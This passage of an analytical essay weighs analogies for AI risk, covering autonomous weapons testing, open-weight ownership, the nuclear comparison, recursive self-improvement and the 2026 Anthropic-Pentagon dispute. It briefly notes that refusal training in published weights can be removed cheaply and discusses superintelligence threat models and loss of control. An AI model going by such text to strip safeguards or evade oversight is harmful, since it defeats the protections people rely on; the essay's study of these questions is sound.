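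A Pentagon directive requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries", meaning enemies who change their methods. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, points out that the directive used to require measures to "ensure" that weapons work as expected, and now requires only "sufficient confidence". He calls this a softer requirement. It is also a more realistic one, because no test can guarantee what an enemy will do.

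Weapons have no good equivalent of Waymo's crash figures. If one counted engagements instead of miles, then by RAND's reasoning about driving, a weapon that made no wrong strikes in 300 engagements would have an error rate below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But someone would have to find out which strikes were wrong, and the evidence may be in rubble behind enemy lines. There is also no equivalent of police crash records for soldiers' mistakes.

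Even if a munition's error rates are measured accurately, the share of its targets that are tanks depends on where it is used. Suppose it recognises 95 percent of tanks and mistakes 1 percent of other vehicles for tanks. In a desert with ten tanks and ten trucks, it would flag an average of 9.5 tanks and 0.1 trucks, so almost every target would be a tank. Near a town with ten tanks and 1,000 other vehicles, the same munition would flag an average of 9.5 tanks and ten other vehicles, so its first target would be about as likely to be a bus or a tractor as a tank.

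**An enemy who adapts.** Unlike a Waymo, a weapon has an enemy who constantly tries to make it fail. The Department of Defense therefore counts jamming, decoys and other countermeasures among the causes of failure. Horowitz described how Ukraine responded when Russian jamming kept cutting the radio links to its drones. The Ukrainians tried fibre-optic cables several kilometres long, and gave some drones software that can complete the last kilometre without an operator.

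Each such change makes earlier results less useful, so a weapon's record can lose its value as soon as the enemy covers its tanks or builds convincing fakes. Waymo's record, by contrast, becomes more informative with every mile. The directive sensibly requires testers to show that the weapon's software can be reprogrammed quickly, and it requires a new senior review if the expected countermeasures differ substantially. But a weapon still has to start a new record after it is retrained.

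Horowitz's condition about accountability does not depend on the technology. He says American and international law make people responsible for the use of force whether they use a bow and arrow or an autonomous weapon. In his view, the condition is met when a trained commander decides to launch the weapon.

Tan gives a case in which it may not be enough. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones are now allowed to hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they do, and break the law of war, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. Under the directive, a weapon that can't complete an attack as its commander intended must break it off or request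 input from an operator. If the enemy has jammed the radio link, the weapon can't reach an operator and must break off the attack, and an army that is losing may not want weapons that do this.

The directive leaves much of this to officials' judgement. It bans no type of weapon, although Lawfare describes a common belief that it does. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". American diplomats said in 2016 that this phrase was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the setting. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy defence secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic wrote that, as far as outsiders could tell, nobody had ever used the review process. In 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September,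 according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

Horowitz trusts militaries to be careful because their soldiers' lives depend on weapons that work. This is a good reason to expect few weapons that turn on their owners or miss the enemy, but a weaker reason to expect few mistakes that kill only strangers. Schneider also asked how much the rules would matter under leaders who might ignore them. Horowitz answered that this would be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all, rather than an argument about autonomous weapons in particular. But a tank crew can refuse an unlawful order. Autonomous weapons need fewer people who could refuse, so it matters more who gives the orders.

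The comparison with Waymo therefore works best for a weapon like the Phalanx, which defends a ship against missiles under an operator's supervision, and worst for a munition that searches among civilians for an enemy who is trying to fool it.

### Who may own one?

Tanks also appear in arguments about ownership. Private individuals may own cars but generally not armed tanks, and no country lets them own nuclear weapons. If a society allows or forbids machines according to how dangerous they are, it should be possible to place open weights on this scale.

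In both the United States and Britain, the strictest controls on tanks apply to the gun and its ammunition, while the hull is treated more like a very heavy vehicle. In the United States, a private person can buy a tank with disabled guns, and collectors do. Federal law also permits a working cannon, but classes it as a "destructive device" that the owner must register, and each explosive shell counts as another such device. Some states are stricter. In Britain, collectors normally have to deactivate the gun.

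This suggests regulating models by what they can do, whatever their size or name. But the comparison is misleading about disabling, because a model's safeguards can be easier to undo than a tank's. Restoring a deactivated tank gun takes a workshop and considerable skill. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but once they publish the weights, other people can train the refusals away at modest cost.

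Hinton and Lessig put very capable open models at the forbidden end of the scale. The physicist Sidney Perkowitz expressed a similar fear about military AI in Nautilus' *The Case Against an Autonomous Military* (2018). He thought AI built to kill was a much more pressing danger than accidents with self-driving cars. He worried that a group like ISIS could acquire it, and that a dictator could use it to pick out victims by skin colour more cheaply than he could build nuclear weapons.

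Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued the opposite in July 2024, when his company was publishing the weights of its Llama models. He wrote that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can keep bad actors in check because they have more computing power. In the tank analogy, this means letting everyone have a tank and relying on the army to have more. The argument is plausible where computing power helps defenders, as when they search their own software for flaws before attackers do. It is much less plausible where one successful attack does harm that no amount of computing power can undo.

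Both sides speak as if each object had a fixed level of danger. This is roughly true of a tank, which can destroy only what is within range of its gun, needs a crew, fuel and shells, and costs about as much to build a second time. A model's weights cost almost nothing to copy, and most copies will be used for harmless tasks such as drafting emails. If a million people download a model and one in 100,000 of them wants to do serious harm, the danger depends on how much the model adds to what those ten people could already do, and that changes as tools and defences improve. Some open-weight models are therefore comparable to cars, and some future ones might be comparable to nuclear weapons, so a single rule for all of them would be wrong for many.

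### The tanks of 1940

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has used the longbow to argue that new machines win battles. In September 2026 he announced Project Agincourt, which is to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command for American drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that he named the project after the 1415 battle in which an outnumbered English army defeated the French with the longbow, which he called a new technology. She points out that France later won the war. The longbow was not new in 1415, since English archers had used it at Crécy in 1346.

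The campaign of 1940 is a better test of how much tanks themselves affect who wins, because both sides had them. Germany had about 2,500 tanks when it attacked in the west on 10 May, while France and its allies had more, perhaps 4,000. Well over half of the German tanks were light models armed only with machine guns or a small cannon. The best French tanks had thicker armour and more powerful guns than most of their opponents. German tanks still reached the Channel in ten days, and France signed an armistice on 22 June.

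Organisation explains much of this. Germany concentrated its tanks in ten armoured divisions, with infantry, engineers and artillery that could keep up with them. France had a few armoured divisions, some of them only months old, but spread many of its tanks among battalions that supported the infantry. German tanks usually had radios, which many French tanks lacked. In most French tanks the commander also had to load, aim and fire the gun, which left him little time to look around or direct anyone else. At the decisive crossing of the Meuse near Sedan, German infantry and engineers went first, in boats and under cover of air attacks, and the tanks followed once there was a bridge.

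Organisation was one of several causes. Allied commanders had sent many of their best mobile units into Belgium, away from the main attack, and the Germans were lucky that nobody bombed their columns effectively on the narrow roads of the Ardennes. The tanks' specifications also mattered. In the village of Stonne, one heavily armoured French tank is credited with destroying 13 German tanks while German shells bounced off it.

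Specifications therefore predict the outcome of a fight between two tanks fairly well, but they are a poor guide to a campaign. Anyone who had compared only numbers, armour and guns in April 1940 would probably have picked the wrong winner. An AI model's size and test scores are similarly incomplete evidence of the harm it will do. A forecaster also needs to know how well the model's users work together and how prepared their opponents are. A disciplined criminal group with a weaker model could do more damage than an amateur with a stronger one.

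Hegseth's plan puts more weight on organisation than his longbow story does, since it mainly aims to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Horowitz's greatest worry is also about organisation, and comparing weapons' range and accuracy would not reveal it. He fears a rogue drone swarm less than senior leaders who trust AI tools too much when they plan operations. He says soldiers in the field have training, procedures and incentives to guard against such errors, but these don't necessarily apply to senior leaders.

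### The network that learned the weather

Tanks also feature in a famous cautionary tale about AI. The US Army wants a neural network that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers train one on photographs of woods with and without tanks, and it also works perfectly on photographs they had held back. But when the Army tries it on new pictures, it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

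This probably never happened. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, collects dozens of versions and finds that they disagree about almost everything. The events take place in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and what the network actually detects is clouds, shadows, the time of day or how the film was developed. Nobody cites an original report. The earliest printed version that Gwern found is a 1992 article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who called the story a "legend", although Hubert Dreyfus told it without that word in a book he published the same year.

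The story probably began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled asking at a talk in the early 1960s about a network that detected tanks. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern thinks the speakers may have been Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a system to find tanks in aerial photographs. There is no sign that Fredkin was right about their system. It probably could not have made this mistake, because their method removed differences in overall brightness. The system worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, so Kanal and Randall could not publish results that might have stopped the rumour.

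Similar mistakes do happen. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich had students photograph insects in alcohol, one species at a time, and his classifier learned to recognise the bubbles, which differed from day to day. In the Second World War the Soviet army used its own tanks to train dogs to carry explosives to enemy tanks. In battle some of the dogs ran to Soviet tanks instead, perhaps because they recognised the smell of the fuel.

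Gwern thinks people should use real cases like these instead of repeating the legend. He argues that networks trained on large and varied image collections seldom fail so completely. That is less reassuring for a munition trained on a small set of pictures of one army's vehicles. He also fears that the legend makes people complacent, because its network fails in a way that anyone can spot by comparing the photographs. Modern networks can do well in every ordinary test and then fail on an image designed to fool them. If a network is used to find tanks, the tank crews have the most reason to design such an image.

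## What does the comparison with nuclear weapons show?

People who compare AI with nuclear technology may mean any of four things. They compare it with the bomb when they argue about how much harm AI could do, with the Cold War arms race when they argue about how rival governments will behave, and with a nuclear reactor when they argue about accidents. When they argue about AI that helps to build better AI, they compare it with a chain reaction, which occurs in both bombs and reactors.

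An objection to one of these comparisons may not apply to the others. For example, a language model's lack of explosive force matters if someone likens it to a bomb, but not if they are arguing about whether the United States and China will race to build the most capable model.

### The bomb

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as "pandemics and nuclear war". According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

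The signatories compared the priority these risks deserve, rather than the technologies behind them. Pandemics are on the same list, and they have little in common with bombs except the number of people they can kill. In this argument by analogy, F is the capacity to kill a large share of humanity, and P is deserving every government's attention. The link between F and P is strong, and it doesn't depend on whether AI has anything like nuclear fuel or fallout. But the argument assumes that AI has F, and no fact about nuclear weapons can show that. The press release's headline went further than the statement by putting the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War".

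*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) objected that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI, whereas Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons do. AI has become far more capable since then, so that assessment of the evidence is out of date. There can also be evidence of a danger before it has been demonstrated. The physicist Leo Szilard was right to worry about atomic bombs years before anyone built one. By 1939, though, physicists had measured the energy that a splitting uranium atom releases and knew that it gave off spare neutrons, so they could begin to calculate whether a bomb would work. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for extinction by AI.

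Another reply to the statement, *Today's AI Threat* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that AI is more like a nuclear winter than a nuclear blast, because it disrupts the systems that societies depend on. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests, and people would starve far from any explosion. The article's examples are disinformation, polarisation and fake media, which are far less severe than extinction. Still, the comparison with nuclear winter gives people a reason to watch for many smaller failures that make each other worse, rather than for the one dangerous model that the comparison with a blast suggests.

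### Deterring a rival's AI project

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept enough protected nuclear weapons to destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Because neither could win a nuclear war, neither had a reason to start one. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) dates it to the 1960s, after the Soviet Union had closed much of the American lead.

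*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a version of mutual assured destruction for AI, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first country to build it might dominate every other country, or lose control of it and endanger them all. Either way, rivals would have reason to stop that country from building it. They could start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. If every government knows that its rivals would do this, none should make an all-out attempt to build superintelligence.

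The threat to sabotage a rival's AI project differs from the threat of nuclear retaliation in its timing. A government retaliates after a nuclear attack, which it could hardly fail to notice, but it has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds, so it needs to know how far its rival has got. The bombing of unfinished nuclear programmes is a closer precedent. In June 2025 Israel and the United States struck Iran's uranium plants, which Iran had kept running through years of sabotage and threats. This history suggests that such attacks can delay a programme without persuading a government to give it up.

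A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a government gains G if its project succeeds and loses C if its rivals wreck it, and that they wreck it with probability p. On average, the attempt is worthwhile if:

(1 − p)G > pC

If success is worth nine times what is lost when a project is stopped, rivals must be able to stop more than nine in ten projects to make an attempt a bad bet. Nuclear deterrence can work even when the loss is much less likely, because the loss is the destruction of the country.

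*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence, adds that developers might protect their projects so well against hackers and saboteurs that only missiles could stop them. A rival would then have to choose between letting the project succeed and launching an attack that could lead to nuclear war. The paper also describes an advantage of the scheme, which is that the threat of sabotage slows both sides down instead of speeding them up as a race does.

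### A reactor under the stands

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare AI with a nuclear reactor in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They believe that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), the lessons they draw from reactors are that a self-amplifying process can move too fast for people to react, and that the margin between a useful level and a disastrous one may be small.

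*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the book, describes the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in 1942 under the stands of a rackets court at the University of Chicago. The reactor was a heap of graphite and uranium with no containment building. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits that each split causes. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. On 2 December, Fermi had a control rod pulled out far enough to raise k to 1.0006. The reactor's radioactivity then doubled about every two minutes. After 28 minutes it had increased about 16,000 times, and Fermi shut the reactor down.

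It grew this slowly because about 0.65 percent of the neutrons are delayed, appearing up to a minute or so after the split. The rest, called prompt neutrons, appear at once. At k = 1.0006, the reaction takes about 1,155 rounds of splitting to double. A round of prompt neutrons takes roughly a thousandth of a second in a graphite pile, so without the delayed neutrons the output would have doubled about every second. If k rises more than about 0.65 percent above 1, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the growth, and the output can double in a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to push a rod back in.

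Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that Fermi's understanding was almost all that protected Chicago. He knew where the danger began and stopped well short of it. They think nobody understands AI nearly so well. They also admit that Fermi was gambling, because even experts miss things. In 1954, for example, an American hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo exploded with far more force than its designers had predicted, because they had not realised that one form of the lithium inside it would react.

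This is a good argument for finding out how AI works before making it much more powerful. It is weaker evidence that AI has a threshold like the reactor's. Physicists got the figure of 0.65 percent by measuring neutrons, and nobody has measured anything similar for AI. Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares do not make clear why they expect a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to defeat humanity. Without such a break, developers may be able to use each generation of models to make the next one safer. He also shows that someone could easily reverse the comparison, because nuclear weapons descended from deadly explosives, while AI had so far descended mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants.

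Crossing the threshold does not always cause a disaster, even in a reactor. Operators of some research reactors cross it on purpose for a few thousandths of a second. The fuel in these reactors sustains the reaction less well as it heats up, so the burst ends by itself. Engineers could design such reactors only because they had the kind of understanding that Yudkowsky and Soares say is missing in AI. But these reactors show that self-amplification alone doesn't make a machine uncontrollable.

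### When one improvement leads to another

The multiplication factor also helps with arguments about AI that improves AI. Companies can use AI to do AI research, and the resulting models may be even better at that research. Hendrycks and colleagues call this loop "intelligence recursion" once it runs without people.

Suppose that one improvement leads to k further improvements of the same size, that each of those leads to k more, and so on. The total, including the original improvement, is:

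S = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Multiplying the series by k gives the same series without the 1, so S − kS = 1. If k is below 1, then:

S = 1 / (1 − k)

The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. When k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A small error in k therefore matters much more when k is close to 1 than when it is low. If researchers estimated k at 0.95, give or take 0.05, the total could be anything from 10 to infinity.

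No real process goes on for ever, since chips, electricity or good ideas would eventually run short, but a limit is reassuring only if it is low. In an imaginary dialogue by Yudkowsky and Soares, one speaker responds that a bullet's speed has a limit too, but the bullet still pierces skin.

The formula also assumes that k stays the same, and in research it may not. Suppose that k starts at 1.2 but falls by 0.1 with each round, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. The process grows at first, as Fermi's pile did, but the total comes to only about 8.4, less than a constant k of 0.9 would produce. But k could also rise if better models become better at choosing which ideas to try. Knowing whether k is above or below 1 today would therefore not be enough to predict whether an explosion will happen.

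The speed of growth depends on how long each round of improvements takes, as well as on k. At k = 1.1, each round is 10 percent bigger than the last, so the size of a round doubles in a little over seven rounds. That takes more than three and a half years if each round means training a new model for six months, but less than two months if each round is a software change that takes a week.

To estimate k for AI, researchers would have to measure how much a better model speeds up research, how much that extra research improves the next model, and how long the cycle takes. They could give two teams the same number of chips and the same problem, let one team use a newer model, and compare the models that the teams produce. They would then have to repeat the experiment with those models to see whether the gain grows or shrinks.

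AI agents already do part of the research at the companies that build them, so by 2026 the loop exists in some form. Common measures of this automation include the share of code that AI writes, the length of the tasks it can finish alone and the share of researchers' tasks it completes. These measures help show how much AI contributes to one round, but k also depends on how much that round adds to the next. Suppose that coding takes up 40 percent of a project and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole project goes only about 1.6 times as fast, because the other 60 percent takes as long as before. k can't be inferred from rapid progress in AI either, because companies have also been spending far more on chips. Evidence that AI does more of the work is a reason to take a high k more seriously, but it can't show whether k is above or below 1.

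### Forty-three attempts to learn from nuclear history

Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, asked what scholars have learned from such comparisons. For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) she searched academic databases and the web for English-language works on AI governance that explicitly drew on nuclear history or policy, and followed up their references. She left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations. That left 43, which she sorted by the problem they address:

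- **The early years of a technology.** These works look at the period from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at international control. Toby Ord, for instance, found that Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb. He concluded that AI companies should not put off safety research in the hope that secrecy will preserve their lead.
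- **International security.** This group includes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and models of technology races. In one such model, research on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.
- **International institutions and agreements.** Many of these works discuss inspections and treaties.
- **Safety rules within one country.** These works borrow from the regulation of nuclear power, for example the principle that an operator must show that its risks are below a set level before it may proceed.

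Hatz's main finding is that the analogy can be useful even though AI and nuclear technology differ greatly. It gives people concepts, such as deterrence, and warnings about policies that failed. It also makes bolder options respectable, because serious people once proposed similar ones. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities.

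She is right about concepts. Mutual assured destruction helps to explain Mutual Assured AI Malfunction partly because they differ, for example in when the attack comes. But a borrowed concept can also mislead. Hatz reports that scholars tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology with many uses outside war.

To serve as a warning, a past case has to resemble the present more closely than her finding suggests. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, by one account because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. This is a warning about AI only if a government today would be in a similar position, behind its rival and asked to stay there. China might be, if the United States proposed a freeze while ahead. The two technologies can differ in almost every other way, but the governments' positions have to match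 in this respect. Bartha's test requires the same kind of match in any argument by analogy.

Hatz also counts it as a useful lesson when researchers discover that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That standard is generous, because an analogy can meet it even when the policy it suggests would fail. The Baruch Plan, a bolder option, shows that a government can propose international control of a technology, but not that such control would work or be wise.

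Her sample also limits what she can conclude. She reviewed people who had chosen to learn from nuclear history and had recommendations to make, so her review is better evidence of how they use the analogy than of whether it improves policy. Critics argue that the analogy does harm. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an AI Frontiers article by the former Pentagon official Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, warns that the analogy inflates hopes of stopping the spread of AI and draws effort away from more practical rules. It could have these effects even if it also widens people's imagination.

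### An atomic agency for AI

Most of this dispute concerns a proposal for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the IAEA was a precedent for regulating technology, as Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert material from them to weapons. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, describes an AI version that would know where the biggest data centres are, check that no chips go missing and that nobody smuggles out a model's weights, and audit the most important models.

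Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on bookkeeping. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains that each facility must list its nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location, and report any changes. Inspectors can then calculate how much is missing:

missing = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 200 and ships 150, it should have 550 left. If inspectors find 540, they have to ask whether measurement errors could explain the missing 10. They can also check what the material is for, because power stations mostly use uranium in which less than 5 percent is the type that splits easily, while weapons generally need about 90 percent. Afina and Lewis add that inspectors can detect tiny traces of such material, which helps to expose secret work. A 1987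 treaty banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked the same from outside. According to Fujimoto and Benz, inspectors told them apart by measuring neutron radiation from their warheads.

The bookkeeping would work for chips, and in one respect better, because inspectors can count chips exactly and identify each by serial number. Krawec compared 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI versions. One AI version was a confidential inventory of a data centre's chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment. She thought it made sense but rated its feasibility as low for now, because no organisation has the power to demand it. She rated the feasibility of voluntary reporting by companies higher, and that of a public database of news, patents and shipping records highest, because researchers could build the database without permission.

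Hatz points out that chips are harder to find than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Counting chips also reveals little about their use. A stock of 90 percent enriched uranium is suspicious in itself because it has few civilian uses, but a hall full of chips might be training a weather model or a model that can attack power grids. Even the finished model may not show whether it will be used for harm. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that a system that helps chemists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Fujimoto and Benz write that experts have no method for detecting AI's potential harms in advance that they would accept as they accept a physical measurement.

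This bookkeeping can't detect the theft of model weights. Stealing 10 kilograms of uranium leaves a plant 10 kilograms short, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing. The nearest nuclear counterpart is the design of a bomb, which spies can also copy, but someone with a stolen design still has to get plutonium or enriched uranium. The weights are the finished model, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. If a company publishes the weights, anyone can copy them without stealing them. An agency that counted chips could therefore monitor the training of new models, but it could do very little about models that people had already copied.

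### Would such an agency work?

Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argues that states act together against a danger only once they agree it is real, and that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. Governments that doubt AI could do so might still agree on a smaller danger, such as AI-assisted attacks on their power grids, and accept inspections because of it. But nuclear history suggests that even agreement about the danger may not be enough. The Baruch Plan failed soon after Hiroshima, when the danger was plain to everyone. According to one work in Hatz's review, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further.

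Afina and Lewis object that AI is essentially software, which is difficult or impossible to contain. They would prefer to regulate it much as the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, which need approval before companies can sell them. The usual reply is that developers need physical chips to train the most capable models. Hatz cites a study of nuclear treaties by Mauricio Baker, who thinks checking compliance could become about as manageable for AI as it has been for nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrate on things like chips and researchers develop the methods in time. This answers the objection for training, but the weights of a trained model can still be copied. Drug-style approval also has a gap, because it covers products that companies want to sell, and a government with a secret military model would not apply.

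Klyman and Piliero point out that companies dominate AI, whereas governments built the bomb. By their count, companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two. Private development makes secrecy and coordination harder, but it does not rule out inspections. The IAEA inspects many privately owned nuclear power stations under agreements with governments.

Horowitz and Kahn argue in the AI Frontiers article that AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that a few countries can keep from everyone else. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them to China, and other countries will in time learn to make good ones. But nuclear controls leak too. Uranium ore is fairly common but hard to enrich, and in the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for enrichment centrifuges from the Netherlands. His network later sold the technology to Iran,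 Libya and North Korea. The controls still slowed the spread of the bomb, and chip controls could likewise delay the spread of AI even if some chips get through.

Horowitz and Kahn also say that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even one crude bomb changes how other countries treat it. AI's military value, they say, rises gradually with its performance. They concede that superintelligence might be an exception, if it gave the first country to build it a lasting advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues' case for sabotage depends on that exception, because a government that expects gradual gains has much less reason to bomb a data centre to prevent the next gain.

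For an inspector, the most serious difference is that better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, a point Horowitz and Kahn mention only briefly. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, so the IAEA can look for roughly the same quantities for decades. But if the computing power needed for some dangerous AI ability halved every year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about ten in a decade. An agency inspecting AI chips would have to keep lowering its threshold until it was inspecting the computers of small businesses.

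## How did the nuclear comparison come to support opposite policies in 2026?

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the nuclear comparison to argue that another company should not sell its chips to China. By early March, the technology analyst Ben Thompson was using it to explain why the US government might destroy Anthropic.

The government was moving to let Nvidia sell China an advanced AI chip called the H200. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei said this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to a Bloomberg report that Thompson quotes in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*.

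The remark is about a dangerous technology spreading to a rival. The comparison works only if the sale adds a great deal to what the buyer already has. A first nuclear weapon would, but China already makes AI chips and capable models, so the H200 would give it more of something it has. How much more depends on the number of chips and what China could make without them, neither of which can be inferred from the comparison. Amodei also had a commercial interest, because Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use the chips.

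### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes their dispute with its maker, Anthropic. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for the public and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

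Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it didn't, he said, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused, and replied that the threats contradicted each other because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

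On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the company's designation as a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to end all business with it. The law he later cited defines such a risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. According to Amodei, no American company had ever received the label.

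Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She pointed out that a senior Pentagon official had emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She thought nobody would write this to a suspected saboteur.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

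Both cases may continue. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would agree, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

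### Thompson's prediction

Thompson wrote his essay a few days after Trump's order. He took Amodei's remark literally and asked what would follow if AI really were like nuclear weapons. His argument has four premises:

1. Some weapons are powerful enough to limit what even the United States can do. It could bomb Iran, but attacking North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, would be far riskier.
2. AI may become that powerful, as Amodei himself has argued.
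3. A company that owns such a technology, and insists on deciding how the military may use it, is building a power that could rival the state.
4. A state that can stop such a rival will not tolerate it.

Thompson concludes that either Anthropic will leave decisions about how the government uses its models to Congress and the President, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

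He presents this as a prediction about how states behave, and says he doesn't want Anthropic destroyed. But he also takes a side. He says he would rather the government held such power than Amodei, whose judgement he distrusts, and he ends by telling Anthropic to adapt. He writes about technology companies for a living and has no obvious commercial stake in the dispute. He does have a personal stake in chip policy, because he has lived in Taipei on and off for more than two decades and thinks China is less likely to attack Taiwan while it depends on chips made there.

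The premise that no state will tolerate such a rival is the hardest to check, because no private company has ever invented a nuclear weapon and then bargained with its government. The Manhattan Project was a US government program from the start. States have sometimes tolerated very powerful companies, as when Britain let the East India Company rule much of India with a private army of more than 200,000 men. Parliament tightened its control in stages and ended Company rule only in 1858, after a rebellion. The Company never threatened London, so the case doesn't refute Thompson, but it shows that a government has options between accepting a company's terms and destroying it.

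Thompson also exaggerates what Anthropic asked for. Anthropic wanted two limits in its contract and was willing to lose the contract over them, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Refusing the Pentagon's business would give Anthropic power over it only if the Pentagon had no other supplier to turn to.

So far, neither of Thompson's outcomes has happened. Anthropic has kept its limits and is still in business. Lin cites news reports that by April the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model. This is only weak evidence against Thompson, because his prediction is about AI that rivals the military, and he accepts that current AI does not.

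### Patel's factories

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answered Thompson in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He had joined a court brief supporting Anthropic, and Amodei had been a guest on his podcast. But he thought the Pentagon could reasonably have refused Anthropic's terms and bought elsewhere. He opposed the attempt to ruin the company for saying no.

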